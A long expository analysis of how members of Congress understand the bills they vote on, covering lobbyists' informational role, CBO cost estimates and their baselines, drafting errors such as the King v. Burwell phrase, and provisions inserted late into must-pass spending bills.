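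Neither McCrain's argument nor Good Authority's compares well-staffed offices with badly staffed ones. The timing fits, but lobbying could have grown for other reasons, such as the growth of government. *The Declining Value of Revolving Door Lobbyists* reports that giving state legislatures more staff had little or no effect on how many former legislators became lobbyists. This is a reason for caution, but an indirect one, because it concerns former members' careers rather than how much current members rely on lobbyists.

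### What former staff are worth

Many of the people who provide this help are former congressional aides. Roughly half of the staff who hope to move to the private sector want to become lobbyists, according to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which is based on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019. Lobbying pays much better than working for Congress. In 2005 the Washington Post reported that lobbying firms were paying the best-connected aides starting salaries of about $300,000.

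When firms hire lobbyists who used to work in Congress, they might be paying for knowledge of legislation or for connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by tracking what happened to lobbyists' revenue when their former bosses left Congress. These lobbyists lost a connection but still knew as much about policy and procedure as before. The study covered 1998 to 2008 and compared them with lobbyists whose connections had not changed, allowing for differences between parties and chambers.

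When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year at the median. The loss was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the departing politician had sat on a powerful committee. Lobbyists whose former bosses had not sat on one lost no measurable revenue.

This is strong evidence that clients pay for access. But about three quarters of the revenue remained, and some of that may have been payment for expertise. The result also fits Hall and Deardorff's model, because a lobbyist whose ally retires loses an office that could use his help.

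In his dissertation, *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, McCrain (2020) took 2,524 former staff who joined lobbying firms and counted how many aides they had once worked with in the same office were still in Congress. The average was about 70. Having 58 more, or one standard deviation, predicted over $118,000 in extra revenue in the first year.

Capable people may both make more friends and attract more clients, so the friendships might not be the cause. McCrain's result held after he controlled for several signs of ability, including how fast a person's salary had risen in Congress, but he acknowledges that he could not observe ability directly. His revenue figures also overstate what each lobbyist brings in, because he credits everyone named on a $50,000 contract with the full $50,000.

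Once McCrain controlled for the jobs lobbyists had held in Congress, a direct connection to a former boss no longer clearly predicted more revenue, but connections to other aides still did. That makes sense if aides do most of the work on bills. A member may therefore be relying on her aide's friendship with a lobbyist while knowing little about it.

Congress has tried to slow the movement of staff into lobbying. Under a 2007 ethics law, staff who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary and then become lobbyists may not contact their old employers in Congress for a year after leaving. Wirsching finds in *Sorting for K Street* that staff responded by keeping their pay just below the threshold. Lobbyists also take government jobs, and Egerod and McCrain find that when one does, the revenue of the firm they leave rises by 36 per cent, or about $320,000 a year. They also find that connections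 to congressional offices are worth more than connections to executive agencies.

These studies measure what clients pay, so they don't show how much a member's office learns from the lobbyists. Still, when an experienced aide leaves, the member loses someone who could explain a bill to her. If he returns as a lobbyist, he can explain bills to her for free, but his clients are paying for his time.

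### Help from someone with a client

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists have little reason to mislead their legislative allies. The two want the same thing, members can usually tell which side a group is on, and a lobbyist caught lying may never get another meeting. On the issue they share, a lobbyist can be a very good person to ask about a clause.

Hall and Deardorff admit that this argument is weaker on details. Suppose a member and a drug company both want faster approval of new medicines. The company's lobbyist offers her a draft that does this, with a definition that covers his client's product but not a competitor's. The draft serves their shared aim, so she may not think to ask about the definition, and he has no reason to mention it.

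Another objection is that lobbyists may not be the specialists the model assumes. Bertrand and colleagues studied about 37,000 lobbyists and used their campaign contributions to infer which politicians they were connected to. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists became more likely to work on defence. A lobbyist who changes subject to follow a politician is unlikely to have years of expertise in the new one, though he could still pass on what his client's experts know or help to count votes.

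The same study found some evidence that lobbyists have expertise. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own side, but the other party's share was larger among the specialists they were connected to than among their lobbyists overall. This doesn't fit well with a model in which lobbyists help only their allies, and it gives politicians a useful second opinion. Clients paid extra for both specialists and well-connected lobbyists, but more consistently for connections.

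The most important objection for representation is that lobbyists' help goes to issues that someone can pay for. In the example with matching help and a high σ, the office took eight hours from its other work. Those hours probably came from a low-priority task, and neither the aide nor the member may ever know what it would have been. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can make representation less equal even if no member does anything unethical. Public interest groups offer help too, but business groups dominate federal lobbying. In the states, *The contingent value of connections* (Strickland, 2023) finds that former legislators who lobby increase the advantage that money gives some interests over others.

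Bombardini and Trebbi acknowledge in *Empirical Models of Lobbying* that no one yet knows how far lobbying pulls policy away from what the public needs. A member who relies on a lobbyist's account of a clause can at least ask who is paying the lobbyist and, if the other side can afford a lobbyist too, call someone on that side.

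## The budget estimate as a stand-in for understanding a bill

Members can also learn about a bill from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which has no clients and works for both parties. CBO estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Its estimate, called a score, reduces a bill of any length to a figure that a member can read in seconds and repeat to voters.

Executive agencies used to produce most of these estimates, and many people suspected that the figures depended on whether the president supported the bill. Congress set up CBO in 1974, after President Nixon threatened to withhold money from programmes that conflicted with his policies. Cross and Gluck quote Alice Rivlin, an early director, who said she had "responsibilities to all committees and indeed to all members".

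### How CBO scores a bill

CBO starts with a baseline, which projects federal spending and revenue over ten years on the assumption that current laws generally stay in place. Its analysts then read the bill and estimate how much it would change spending and revenue relative to that baseline. They take the text as written, without adjusting for what Congress may have intended, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). They allow for changes in behaviour, such as more people claiming a benefit, but a conventional estimate assumes that the bill doesn't change the size of the economy.

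For example, a 2023 railway safety bill would have repaid communities for responding to accidental spills of hazardous materials. Using government records, CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year. Severe spills are rare and could cost several times the average, so the true figure could be quite different. CBO still gives a single amount, aiming for the middle of the likely outcomes.

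The estimated cost can also depend on how CBO reads an unclear sentence. Under a 2019 bill, the Indian Health Service was responsible for the medical care of Native Americans in certain jails, wherever they normally lived. The service thought this could require significantly more care, with longer clinic hours and more staff. CBO concluded that the bill only settled which clinic had to treat whom, and estimated no significant cost. CBO (2025) acknowledges that the service's reading would have led to a higher estimate. A member who looked only at the estimate would not have known that anyone disagreed about what the bill meant.

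For changes to tax law, CBO must use estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff work from large samples of tax returns. The staff don't score technical corrections, which are later bills that fix tax provisions worded differently from what legislators intended. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* explains that the original estimate is taken to reflect the law's intent. A tax bill's score may therefore describe what legislators meant even if the text does something else.

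A published CBO cost estimate usually describes the bill, shows its effects on spending and revenue by year, and explains the basis for the figures. It also covers the cost of new duties for states, local governments and businesses. The total can still mislead a reader who skips the rest. A bill that authorises a programme but leaves the money to a later appropriations bill doesn't change the deficit by itself, as CBO explains in its answers to common questions.

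### Writing the text to fit the score

In Bressman and Gluck's survey of congressional drafters, 15 per cent named CBO, unprompted, as an influence on drafting. One said that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". He said staff start with a number, then "work back and retrofit the policy to the score", sending CBO draft after draft.

CBO keeps its preliminary estimates confidential until a proposal is public. This lets committees try out ideas, but other members see the version that met the budget target and may never learn what the drafters gave up to reach it.

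Sometimes the score affects a single phrase. One drafter said he couldn't add a catch-all term to a list, even when he didn't intend the list to be complete, because the term would raise the estimated cost. Courts often presume that a law excludes whatever its list doesn't mention, so a judge might exclude something that Congress wanted to cover, because the drafter worded the list to satisfy CBO.

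An expiry date can change the score much more. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to the Present Law Baseline* gives yearly figures for the Senate's version of the 2025 tax changes. One change, to the tax treatment of transport benefits from employers, would reduce revenue by $71 million in fiscal 2026 and by $216 million to $255 million in each later year, for a total of $1,951 million by 2034. An expiry date that stopped the losses after fiscal 2030 would have cut the total by about half, to $967 million, without changing the benefit taxpayers received until then.

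Republicans did this on a much larger scale in 2017. Their budget resolution allowed the tax bill to add $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and they made most of its tax cuts for individuals expire after 2025.

Gluck proposed in 2012 that courts should consider the score too. Under her "CBO canon", a judge would choose the reading of an ambiguous provision that best fits the assumptions behind the estimate. Her main example was the Affordable Care Act. CBO had assumed that tax credits for health insurance would be available in every state, but opponents argued in court that the text limited them to states that had set up their own insurance exchanges. One federal appeals court used a CBO report as evidence of what Congress intended, while another found CBO's analysis inconclusive. In a separate case, a district court in Ohio said that CBO "does not and cannot authoritatively interpret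 federal statutes".

The canon would protect members who relied on the score, but they can rarely tell from a total how CBO read a particular clause. The canon makes most sense when members discussed CBO's assumption before they voted. Bressman and Gluck recognise that some people already think CBO has too much influence, and Cross and Gluck accept that the canon could lead Congress to tailor bills even more closely to the score.

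### One bill and two baselines

The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to end after 2025, so CBO assumed in its baseline that taxes would then rise. Extending the cuts therefore counted as a cost. In 2025 Senate Republicans asked for a second estimate of the same bill text, using a "current policy" baseline in which 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue anyway.

Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives both totals for the Senate's version, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives them for the law as enacted. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), by CBO director Phillip Swagel, gives them for the Finance Committee's part of the Senate bill.

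| Effect on deficits, 2025 to 2034 | Current law baseline | Current policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version, late June | up nearly $3.3 trillion | down $507.6 billion |
| Finance Committee's part of it | up nearly $3.5 trillion | down $0.3 trillion |
| Law as enacted | up $3.4 trillion | down $366 billion |

The two baselines differ by about $3.8 trillion, roughly the cost of extending the 2017 tax provisions. The difference was confusing enough that Fortune (2025) reported the Senate bill's $507.6 billion saving as a cost.

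The choice of baseline also affected whether the bill complied with the Senate's reconciliation rules. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked Swagel whether the Finance Committee's part would exceed that committee's $1.5 trillion limit on added deficits, and whether it would add to deficits after 2034. Both answers were yes under CBO's own baseline and no under the one the Budget Committee's Republican chairman had set.

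The current policy baseline is defensible, since a family that pays the same tax rate next year as this year probably won't think it has received a tax cut. But the method leaves out costs when Congress has already used an expiry date to lower a score. Suppose the transport provision had expired after fiscal 2030 and Congress later extended it to 2034. Under current law, the first bill would score $967 million and the extension $985 million, so together they would cover the full cost. Under current policy, the extension would score zero, so neither bill's score would include the $985 million.

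Current law is the better baseline for judging what the 2025 Act cost. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget also preferred it in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, where its total is higher because it includes interest on the extra borrowing.

A large deficit estimate is supposed to lead to automatic spending cuts after a bill passes. Under a 2010 pay-as-you-go law, the White House budget office averages the deficits that new laws add over five years and over ten, and the larger average determines the size of the cuts (CBO 2025). An increase of $3.4 trillion over ten years averages about $340 billion a year. But a November 2025 spending law reset the pay-as-you-go balances to zero, so the White House (2026) reported that no cuts were required.

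### Voting before the score is ready

On 4 May 2017 the House voted 217 to 213 to pass the American Health Care Act, the Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated the budget effects of earlier versions in March, but not yet those of the final text, which included a late amendment that would let states opt out of some insurance rules.

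CBO published its estimate on 24 May. It expected 23 million more people to be uninsured in 2026 than under existing law, compared with 24 million in its last estimate before the vote. It expected the bill to reduce deficits by $119 billion over ten years, down from about $150 billion. Members had therefore voted with fairly close figures, but without CBO's analysis of the opt-outs. CBO thought these could make insurance markets unstable in areas with about one-sixth of the population, where some people with serious health problems might have been unable to buy affordable insurance.

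The repeal later failed in the Senate. Cross and Gluck cite a news report that attributed the failure partly to CBO's estimates of how many people would lose coverage. Those estimates seem to have mattered more than the bill's effect on the deficit.

Swagel (2026), in *The Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, says that CBO finishes an estimate before the floor vote "in almost all cases". But leaders can change a bill after CBO has scored it. According to ThinkAdvisor (2025), CBO estimated that the House's version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would increase deficits by $2.42 trillion, but it published this estimate on 4 June 2025, 13 days after the vote. Members had some earlier figures from CBO, which Brendan Boyle quoted during the debate.

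House members voted without an estimate of how the bill would affect the economy and, in turn, the budget. House rules require this estimate for major bills where practicable, but CBO finished it only after the vote, as a statement reproduced by Claremont McKenna College shows. Republicans had complained that CBO underestimated the economic growth the bill would produce. When CBO included the economic effects, its estimate rose to $2.8 trillion, according to Fortune (2025).

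### How much a score can tell a member

CBO compares its budget projections with actual spending and revenue every year. It reviews its estimates for particular bills only when it has the data. Those estimates are harder to check because, once a bill becomes law, nobody can observe what the government would have spent without it. A good record on the whole budget is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate for a single bill is right.

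Even a careful reading of a law can lead to a wrong forecast. CBO based its first projections of Medicaid enrolment under the Affordable Care Act on the law's requirement that every state expand the programme. In 2012 the Supreme Court effectively made expansion optional, and CBO had to estimate how many states would still expand.

A score also leaves out most of a law's effects outside the federal budget. The 2025 clauses on contempt of court and state AI laws could matter a great deal to people while costing the federal government little, so Mike Flood and Marjorie Taylor Greene could not have learned of them from the bill's total. The total can also make a transfer of costs look like a saving. When Congress cut the federal share of food aid's running costs, the bill's score included the federal saving but not the states' extra expense.

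The best argument for using the score is that somebody independent has to understand the text to produce it. Under CBO policy, analysts consult committee staff about unclear wording but "draw their own conclusions". To score the food-aid cut, an analyst had to look up the older law it changed. That analyst could then answer a member's questions, as CBO's staff regularly do by phone and email. But the analyst had much less reason to study a clause that didn't affect the budget. In addition, CBO's main duty is to committees, so an ordinary member gets help only when CBO has time.

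CBO had 274 staff in March 2026. In 2025 it produced 975 cost estimates, 779 of them for bills other than appropriations, and answered thousands of requests for technical help. Swagel told a House subcommittee that the agency would have to shrink to about 268 staff in 2026, partly to pay for better computer security after someone gained access to some of its emails. He asked for $76.3 million for fiscal 2027, a 2 per cent increase, which would let CBO grow to 285 staff.

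Swagel also asked Congress to restore CBO's access to data on the incomes of students who receive federal grants and loans. The Education Department now gets some of this information directly from the tax authorities, and CBO has no legal right to see it in that form. He warned that from spring 2026 this would significantly reduce CBO's ability to analyse student aid.

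## Drafting errors found after a law was passed

Congress can agree on a policy, get an estimate of its cost and vote for it, then find that the text does something else. Drafters leave out a line, cite the wrong section or combine two committees' work badly, and occasionally a clerk miscopies a figure. Most of these errors do little harm, but one in the 2017 tax law raised taxes that Congress had meant to cut, and four words in the Affordable Care Act led to a Supreme Court case over health insurance for millions of people.

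### Missing lines in the tax code

A wrong cross-reference is usually the easiest error to spot. In one federal statute, the section on revoking probation for refusing a drug test mistakenly cited a rule about domestic violence. Anyone who looked up the citation could see the mistake, and courts applied the rule that Congress had meant.

Someone reading a bill can't look up a line that was left out. The 2017 tax law merged four categories of building improvements into one, called qualified improvement property, according to Tax Stringer's *A Simple Fix to the “Retail Glitch”*. The new category covers most work on the inside of shops, restaurants and other commercial buildings. Congress meant to let businesses deduct the cost from their taxable income over 15 years, but the law omitted the line that put this property in the 15-year class. Property in that class also qualified for a bonus that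 let a business deduct the whole cost in the first year.

But the drafters left the new category off the tax code's list of 15-year property. The improvements were therefore classed with commercial buildings, which are deducted over 39 years and don't qualify for the bonus, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A restaurant that spent $39,000 on a new interior could deduct about $1,000 a year instead of the full amount at once. That was worse than the old law, which had given tenants 15 years, according to Accounting Today's *Tax Strategy*.

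A member who read the whole tax bill could easily have missed this mistake, because it was an omission. To catch it, she would have needed to check the code's list of 15-year property and know that the new category belonged there. People who knew tax law recognised the problem immediately after the bill passed, according to JD Supra's *CARES Act Updates Tax Act*. Congress's intention does not seem to have been in serious doubt, but businesses still waited until 2020 for a correction.

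The same law contained a "grain glitch", which gave farmers a larger deduction for selling crops to cooperatives than to other buyers. Congress fixed this error within about three months, in the March 2018 omnibus.

Congress made a similar mistake with pensions in December 2022. Workers aged 50 and over may put extra money, called catch-up contributions, into 401(k) and similar workplace retirement plans. Congress used Division T of the fiscal 2023 omnibus to require higher earners to make these contributions from income that had already been taxed. WTW's *IRS announces transition relief for Roth catch-up contribution requirement* (2023) explains that Congress also unintentionally deleted a tax code provision that lawyers thought necessary for any catch-up contributions. Read literally, the amended code allowed nobody to make them from 2024.

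The law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *SECURE Act 2.0 catch-up contribution provisions* that "everyone knew this error was unintended," but it wasn't clear how it would be fixed. Pension managers could be sure what Congress meant and still not know whether they could legally act on it.

### Four words in the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 asked each state to set up an exchange, a marketplace where people could buy health insurance. If a state declined, the federal government would set up "such Exchange". People on low and middle incomes could get tax credits towards their premiums, but only if they enrolled through an exchange "established by the State". By 2015, 34 states had left setting up the exchange to the federal government. According to Brookings' *King v. Burwell*, 6.4 million people in those states stood to lose their credits.

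Thomas Christina, a lawyer in South Carolina who advised employers on benefits, noticed the words while working through the Act for his clients. "I wasn't looking for holes in the law," he told Liptak (2015) in *Lawyer Put Health Act in Peril by Pointing Out 4 Little Words*. He presented his discovery at a meeting of conservative lawyers in December 2010, nine months after the Act became law.

The Senate had built its bill from the Finance Committee's version and the health committee's version. Fierce Healthcare's *Four words at heart of King v. Burwell a drafting error* summarises New York Times interviews with more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans who had worked on the Act. Christopher Condeluci, a lawyer for the Finance Committee's Republicans, said that the drafters had overlooked a cross-reference to the federal exchanges. Earlier drafts had treated a state with a federal exchange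 as a "participating state" whose residents could get credits, but Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, did not include that language in the final version. Jeff Bingaman, then a Democratic senator, said that as far as he knew the phrase had "escaped everyone's attention".

*Harry Reid the Inartfully Drafted ACA* (Blackman, 2015) quotes the journalist Steven Brill, who blamed the Affordable Care Act's drafting errors on the rush to finish it. Democrats made their last changes in a separate 55-page bill, so readers had to compare it with the 906-page original to work out what the law would be.

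Both sides in the lawsuit denied that the words were a mistake. The challengers argued that Congress had withheld the credits on purpose, to push states into running their own exchanges. They pointed to a 2009 article in which the law professor Timothy Jost discussed using credits this way, and to a 2012 recording of a former adviser, Jonathan Gruber, telling an audience that a state without its own exchange would lose the credits. The government told the Supreme Court that the phrase was a "term of art" that already covered federal exchanges, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. In the Cato Institute's *NYT Shows No One Buys Government's “Term of Art” Argument*, one of the people who developed the challenge replied that drafters who called the phrase inadvertent were conceding that it did not cover federal exchanges.

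He had a point about the government's argument, but the drafters' account is the most believable of the three. A threat can influence states only if they know about it. Robert Weiner, a former Justice Department official, said there was no sign that anyone in Congress thought they were threatening the states, and a federal judge found no evidence that anyone there had read Jost's article. CBO had also assumed that credits would be available in every state.

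Both sides based arguments on the fact that members hadn't read the bill. The Act's supporters said Congress couldn't have intended a penalty that the Act's fiercest opponents took nine months to find. Josh Blackman, a law professor who supported the challengers, told Liptak it was "extremely doubtful that any senators read the entire bill". If so, he argued, it was hard to identify any single intention, and the text was the best evidence of what the majority had voted for.

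In *King v. Burwell* (June 2015), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that people could get the Affordable Care Act's tax credits in every state. The challengers had argued that the phrase "an Exchange established by the State" limited the credits to states that ran their own insurance exchanges. The official summary of the ruling calls their arguments from plain meaning "strong" and says the Act contains "more than a few examples of inartful drafting". The majority relied on how the parts of the Act fitted together. Without the credits, insurance would cost many people more than 8 per cent of their income, which would exempt them from the requirement to buy it. Insurers would still have to accept sick customers at the same price as healthy ones, so premiums would rise and more healthy people would drop out. The Court thought it implausible that Congress had designed the federal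 exchanges to fail. Antonin Scalia, in dissent, saw no ambiguity in the phrase.

The people who wrote the Act were alive and willing to explain it, but the Court largely ignores what legislators say about a law after passing it, as the columnist Megan McArdle pointed out in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints*. The Court has good reason to do so, since a drafter who knows which point will decide a lawsuit may remember whatever helps his side. Anyone with a question about the four words therefore needed to ask it before the vote.

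### A figure that the House and Senate did not share

In February 2006 the House appears to have passed a bill that contained a different number from the version the Senate had approved. The bill, which became the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, limited how long Medicare would pay to rent medical equipment. Late on 19 December 2005 Republican leaders settled on 36 months for oxygen equipment and 13 months for other items, such as hospital beds. The House passed that version the next morning. The Senate then removed three provisions that broke the Byrd rule and passed the rest by 51 to 50, so the House had to vote again.

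A Senate clerk preparing the official copy for the House wrote 36 months for both kinds of equipment, instead of 13 months for one of them. According to *A Chronicle of the Republican Reconciliation Spending Cuts Bill*, a partisan but detailed account by House Budget Committee Democrats, the 13-month limit would have saved $700 million over five years. The 36-month limit would have cost $1.3 billion, a difference of $2 billion.

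According to the Democrats, who cite press reports, House Republican leaders knew about the error by mid-January. They could have asked the Senate to take back the bill and correct it, or passed a resolution with the Senate to fix the number. They did neither, perhaps because they were unsure of their majority, and on 1 February 2006 the House passed the incorrect copy by 216 to 214. The clerk then restored the 13 months in the final version, which the Speaker and the president signed. A House member who read the provision before voting would have seen a clear, plausible number and had no reason to doubt it.

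Several people challenged the Act in court because the Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same bill. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected to paying the extra $100 that another part of the Act added to the fee for filing a civil case. Eleven House members brought their own suit, *Conyers v. Bush*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed.

Courts rejected these cases without deciding what the House had passed. They applied the enrolled-bill rule from the Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark*. An enrolled bill is the final copy that goes to the president. Courts treat the signatures of both chambers' presiding officers on it as conclusive proof that Congress passed that text, and won't look at journals, committee reports or earlier copies that suggest otherwise. The government's lawyers, Clement, Keisler and colleagues,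 wrote in *Public Citizen v. United States Dist. Ct* that two appeals courts and five district courts had applied the rule to the 2005 Act by November 2007.

The 1892 Court adopted the rule out of respect for the other branches of government, and because it thought an occasional provision becoming law by mistake or even fraud was better than letting anyone challenge any statute by searching through old papers. The second reason is persuasive, since the 2005 Act alone changed Medicare, Medicaid and hurricane relief, and people had already acted on it. But the rule leaves the accuracy of the final text to clerks and presiding officers, and the Speaker signed a text of the 2005 Act containing a different number from the one his chamber had just approved.

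### Getting an error repaired

Congress can fix a drafting error by passing a technical correction. Agencies can also issue guidance on how they will apply the faulty text, and courts can interpret that text.

| Error | Law enacted | Who settled it, and when | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain glitch | December 2017 | Congress, March 2018 | 3 months |
| Catch-up contributions | December 2022 | Tax authority, August 2023 | 8 months |
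| Building improvements | December 2017 | Congress, March 2020 | 2 years 3 months |
| "Established by the State" | March 2010 | Supreme Court, June 2015 | 5 years 3 months |

Technical corrections to a law must pass both chambers, and opponents in the Senate can filibuster them. The 2017 tax law had passed through reconciliation with no Democratic votes, but correcting it normally took 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed help from Democrats who had opposed the law. Accounting Today reports that "political wrangling" held up the correction on building improvements because Democrats wanted something from Republicans. Congress later passed the correction in the CARES Act, the emergency response to the coronavirus, and applied it retroactively.

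Polarisation makes this problem worse. When members of both parties have voted for a law, both have some reason to make it work. When only one party has, the other can demand something in return for its help or leave the fault in place as evidence that the law was bad. Republicans who wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act controlled the House from January 2011, the month after Christina presented his discovery, and had no reason to add the missing cross-reference. These cases make the explanation plausible but don't show how many corrections polarisation has blocked.

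An agency can respond to a drafting error before Congress corrects it. On 25 August 2023 the IRS (2023), the federal tax authority, announced that workers aged 50 and over could keep making catch-up contributions after 2023. It also gave employers until 2026 to comply with the new rule for higher earners. Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Announces Administrative Transition Period for SECURE Act 2.0 Catch-Up Contribution Provisions* describes the notice as an effective admission of the drafting error and says nobody had yet introduced a bill to correct it.

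The IRS had tried the same approach with the health insurance credits, issuing a rule in 2012 that made them available in every state, but challengers sued and the question stayed unsettled for three more years. By contrast, hardly anyone had a reason to sue to stop older workers from saving for retirement. Guidance therefore works best for errors that nobody wants to exploit.

Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. Judges may also notice faults that Congress has missed. Katzmann's *A mechanism for 'statutory housekeeping'* describes a project through which appeals courts tell Congress about possible technical flaws, mainly to show drafters how judges read their work rather than to press for new laws. Even very careful revision leaves mistakes. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel rewrites whole titles of the U.S. Code for Congress to enact, and slides published by the Federal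 Depository Library Program (2026) describe follow-up bills to correct errors in the rewritten versions.

### How common errors are

Famous cases don't show how often Congress makes drafting errors. People hear about a mistake when somebody has a lot of money or a political cause at stake, and a list of such mistakes leaves out the provisions Congress got right.

The political scientist Jonathan Lewallen looked for a more systematic measure in *Legislative Error and the “Politics of Haste”*, which studied corrected legislation in the Senate from 1981 to 2012. He used "star prints", corrected editions of bills and committee reports marked with small black stars on the title page, according to LSE's *Why Congressional Republicans may come to regret moving so quickly*. Congress issues a star print to replace the whole document even if only one word is wrong.

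Lewallen found more errors when one party controlled both chambers, when a party had just won its majority and when committee members were inexperienced. He told Vice that errors are also more likely when legislators write bills quickly, which supports the common view that haste causes mistakes. The last-minute changes of December 2005 fit that view. But a party that controls both chambers may also attempt bigger and more complicated bills, which have more chances for error.

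Star prints also record only the errors that someone caught and thought worth a reprint to correct. A committee with careful staff might issue more of them than a careless one and still produce better laws. The number of star prints is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes remain in enacted laws, which matters more to a member who relied on a summary.

Some drafting errors remain in law without becoming well known. CBO noted apparent drafting errors in two sections of the Deficit Reduction Act and estimated that correcting them would save another $713 million over five years. Neither chamber had acted on them when the Congressional Research Service wrote *Budget Reconciliation Legislation in 2005-2006 Under the FY2006 Budget Resolution*.

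The enrolled-bill rule makes it harder to count differences between the text Congress passed and the text the president signed. Clement and colleagues told the Supreme Court that disputes over such differences seemed rare, but also that without the rule litigants would have a strong incentive to search the Congressional Record for clerical errors. With the rule in place, a litigant who found an error would still lose, so few people have a reason to look.

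## Provisions slipped into bills that had to pass

Some clauses that surprise members after a vote are in the bill on purpose. In November 2025 Senate leaders added one to a spending bill that let senators sue the government for $500,000 each time it had obtained their phone records without telling them. Congress needed the bill to end a 43-day shutdown, and the House passed it on 12 November. A week later the House voted unanimously to repeal the clause.

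### How a clause gets in late

A bill often changes after it leaves committee. The member in charge of it on the floor can offer a manager's amendment, which puts many changes to one vote. Party leaders can replace the whole text with a version they have negotiated. Sometimes a conference committee drawn from both chambers settles the differences between their versions, and members can then only accept or reject the result.

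Members tend to settle the large questions in these talks and leave the rest to aides, who write the language and can add a clause that looks minor. Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, told the Senate in 2004 that "it is sometimes staff who add an idea" (Senate Finance Committee, *Finance Committee Jurisdiction Over Tax Issues*, 2004). He complained that aides avoided his committee's scrutiny this way.

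Negotiators on a spending bill also publish an explanatory statement with instructions to agencies on how to use the money. Only the text of the bill is legally binding (Copeland 2008, *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*), but agencies have good reason to follow the statement because they will ask the same committees for money next year. Negotiators can therefore also use the statement to give agencies instructions that few members will see.

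The single vote on the whole package then protects the clause. Ryan and Minkoff, in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*, explain why this works so well in spending bills. If an ordinary bill fails, existing law stays in place, but if a spending bill fails, its programmes lose their money. Suppose keeping the government open is worth 10 units to a member, and a clause she dislikes does 3 units of harm. She would vote against the clause on its own. But if her vote decides whether the spending bill passes, voting yes leaves her with 7 units and voting no leaves her with none. Even if she has read the clause, she will accept it as long as it does less than 10 units of harm.

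Attaching a provision to a bill that has to pass does not always protect it. In 2013 the House tried to use a spending bill to defund and delay the Affordable Care Act. Senate Democrats and President Obama preferred a shutdown to accepting those provisions, and the government shut down.

### Clauses that few members had noticed

US copyright law lets musicians who signed away their rights reclaim them after 35 years, which for contracts from 1978 meant 2013. They can't reclaim a "work made for hire", which belongs to the employer, or whoever commissioned it, for the full term of copyright. In 1999 Congress added four words, "as a sound recording", to the list of commissioned works that can count as works made for hire. The words were in a satellite television act that leaders had put into that year's omnibus spending law. They appeared under the heading "Technical Amendments", according to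 the Congressional Research Service's *The “Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000”*.

Congress had held no hearings on the change. Chaitovitz wrote in *C’right Change Spells Trouble For Artists* that congressional staff had added it at a closed-door meeting, and later accounts attributed it to a committee aide. According to a press account quoted in *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanians*, a 2011 blog post by B12 Partners, a veteran lobbyist named Cone found the change while the bill was still pending. She had received a tip and knew what she was looking for, but she searched one copyright bill and the first title of the satellite act before finding it "on a fluke".

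The House held a hearing in May 2000, six months after the change became law. In her testimony, *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire*, Peters (2000), the head of the Copyright Office, welcomed the chance for both sides to give their views. Congress repealed the change that autumn. In the repeal, printed in the Congressional Record, it struck the four words and told courts to draw no conclusion from their addition or removal.

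In November 2004 an omnibus spending bill reached senators at 6 a.m. on a Saturday, and they had to vote that day. The bill and its explanatory text ran to 3,646 pages. Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, asked each of his aides to read the parts they knew about, according to his statement in the Congressional Record. Steve Bailey, a tax counsel with more than 20 years' experience, took the section on the Treasury and found a 60-word paragraph that required the IRS to give anyone chosen by the chairman of either Appropriations Committee access to its facilities and to "any tax returns or return information contained therein". The paragraph set aside existing privacy law and contained the word "hereafter", which lawyers read as making a provision permanent instead of letting it expire with the year's funding.

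Grassley's staff had found the paragraph that morning too, but the negotiators rebuffed them until more senators got involved. Max Baucus, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, complained that senators had "no ability to change the bill", according to the Senate Finance Committee (2004). So senators passed the omnibus together with a resolution that kept it from the president until the House agreed to remove the paragraph. Congress also had to pass another stopgap in the meantime, as the Congressional Record shows.

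Ernest Istook, the House subcommittee chairman whose name senators had linked to the paragraph, denied writing it. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Honest Mistakes’ or ‘Beyond the Pale’?* reports that he said the IRS had written it at the request of committee staff. In answers published by Tax Notes, the IRS commissioner said his staff modelled the language on a rule that lets aides to the tax-writing committees inspect returns, and that those aides use the rule to visit processing centres. A long-serving House Appropriations aide took responsibility and said the committee had only wanted to check how the IRS was spending its money. That explanation is believable, but a later chairman could have used the power for anything the wording allowed.

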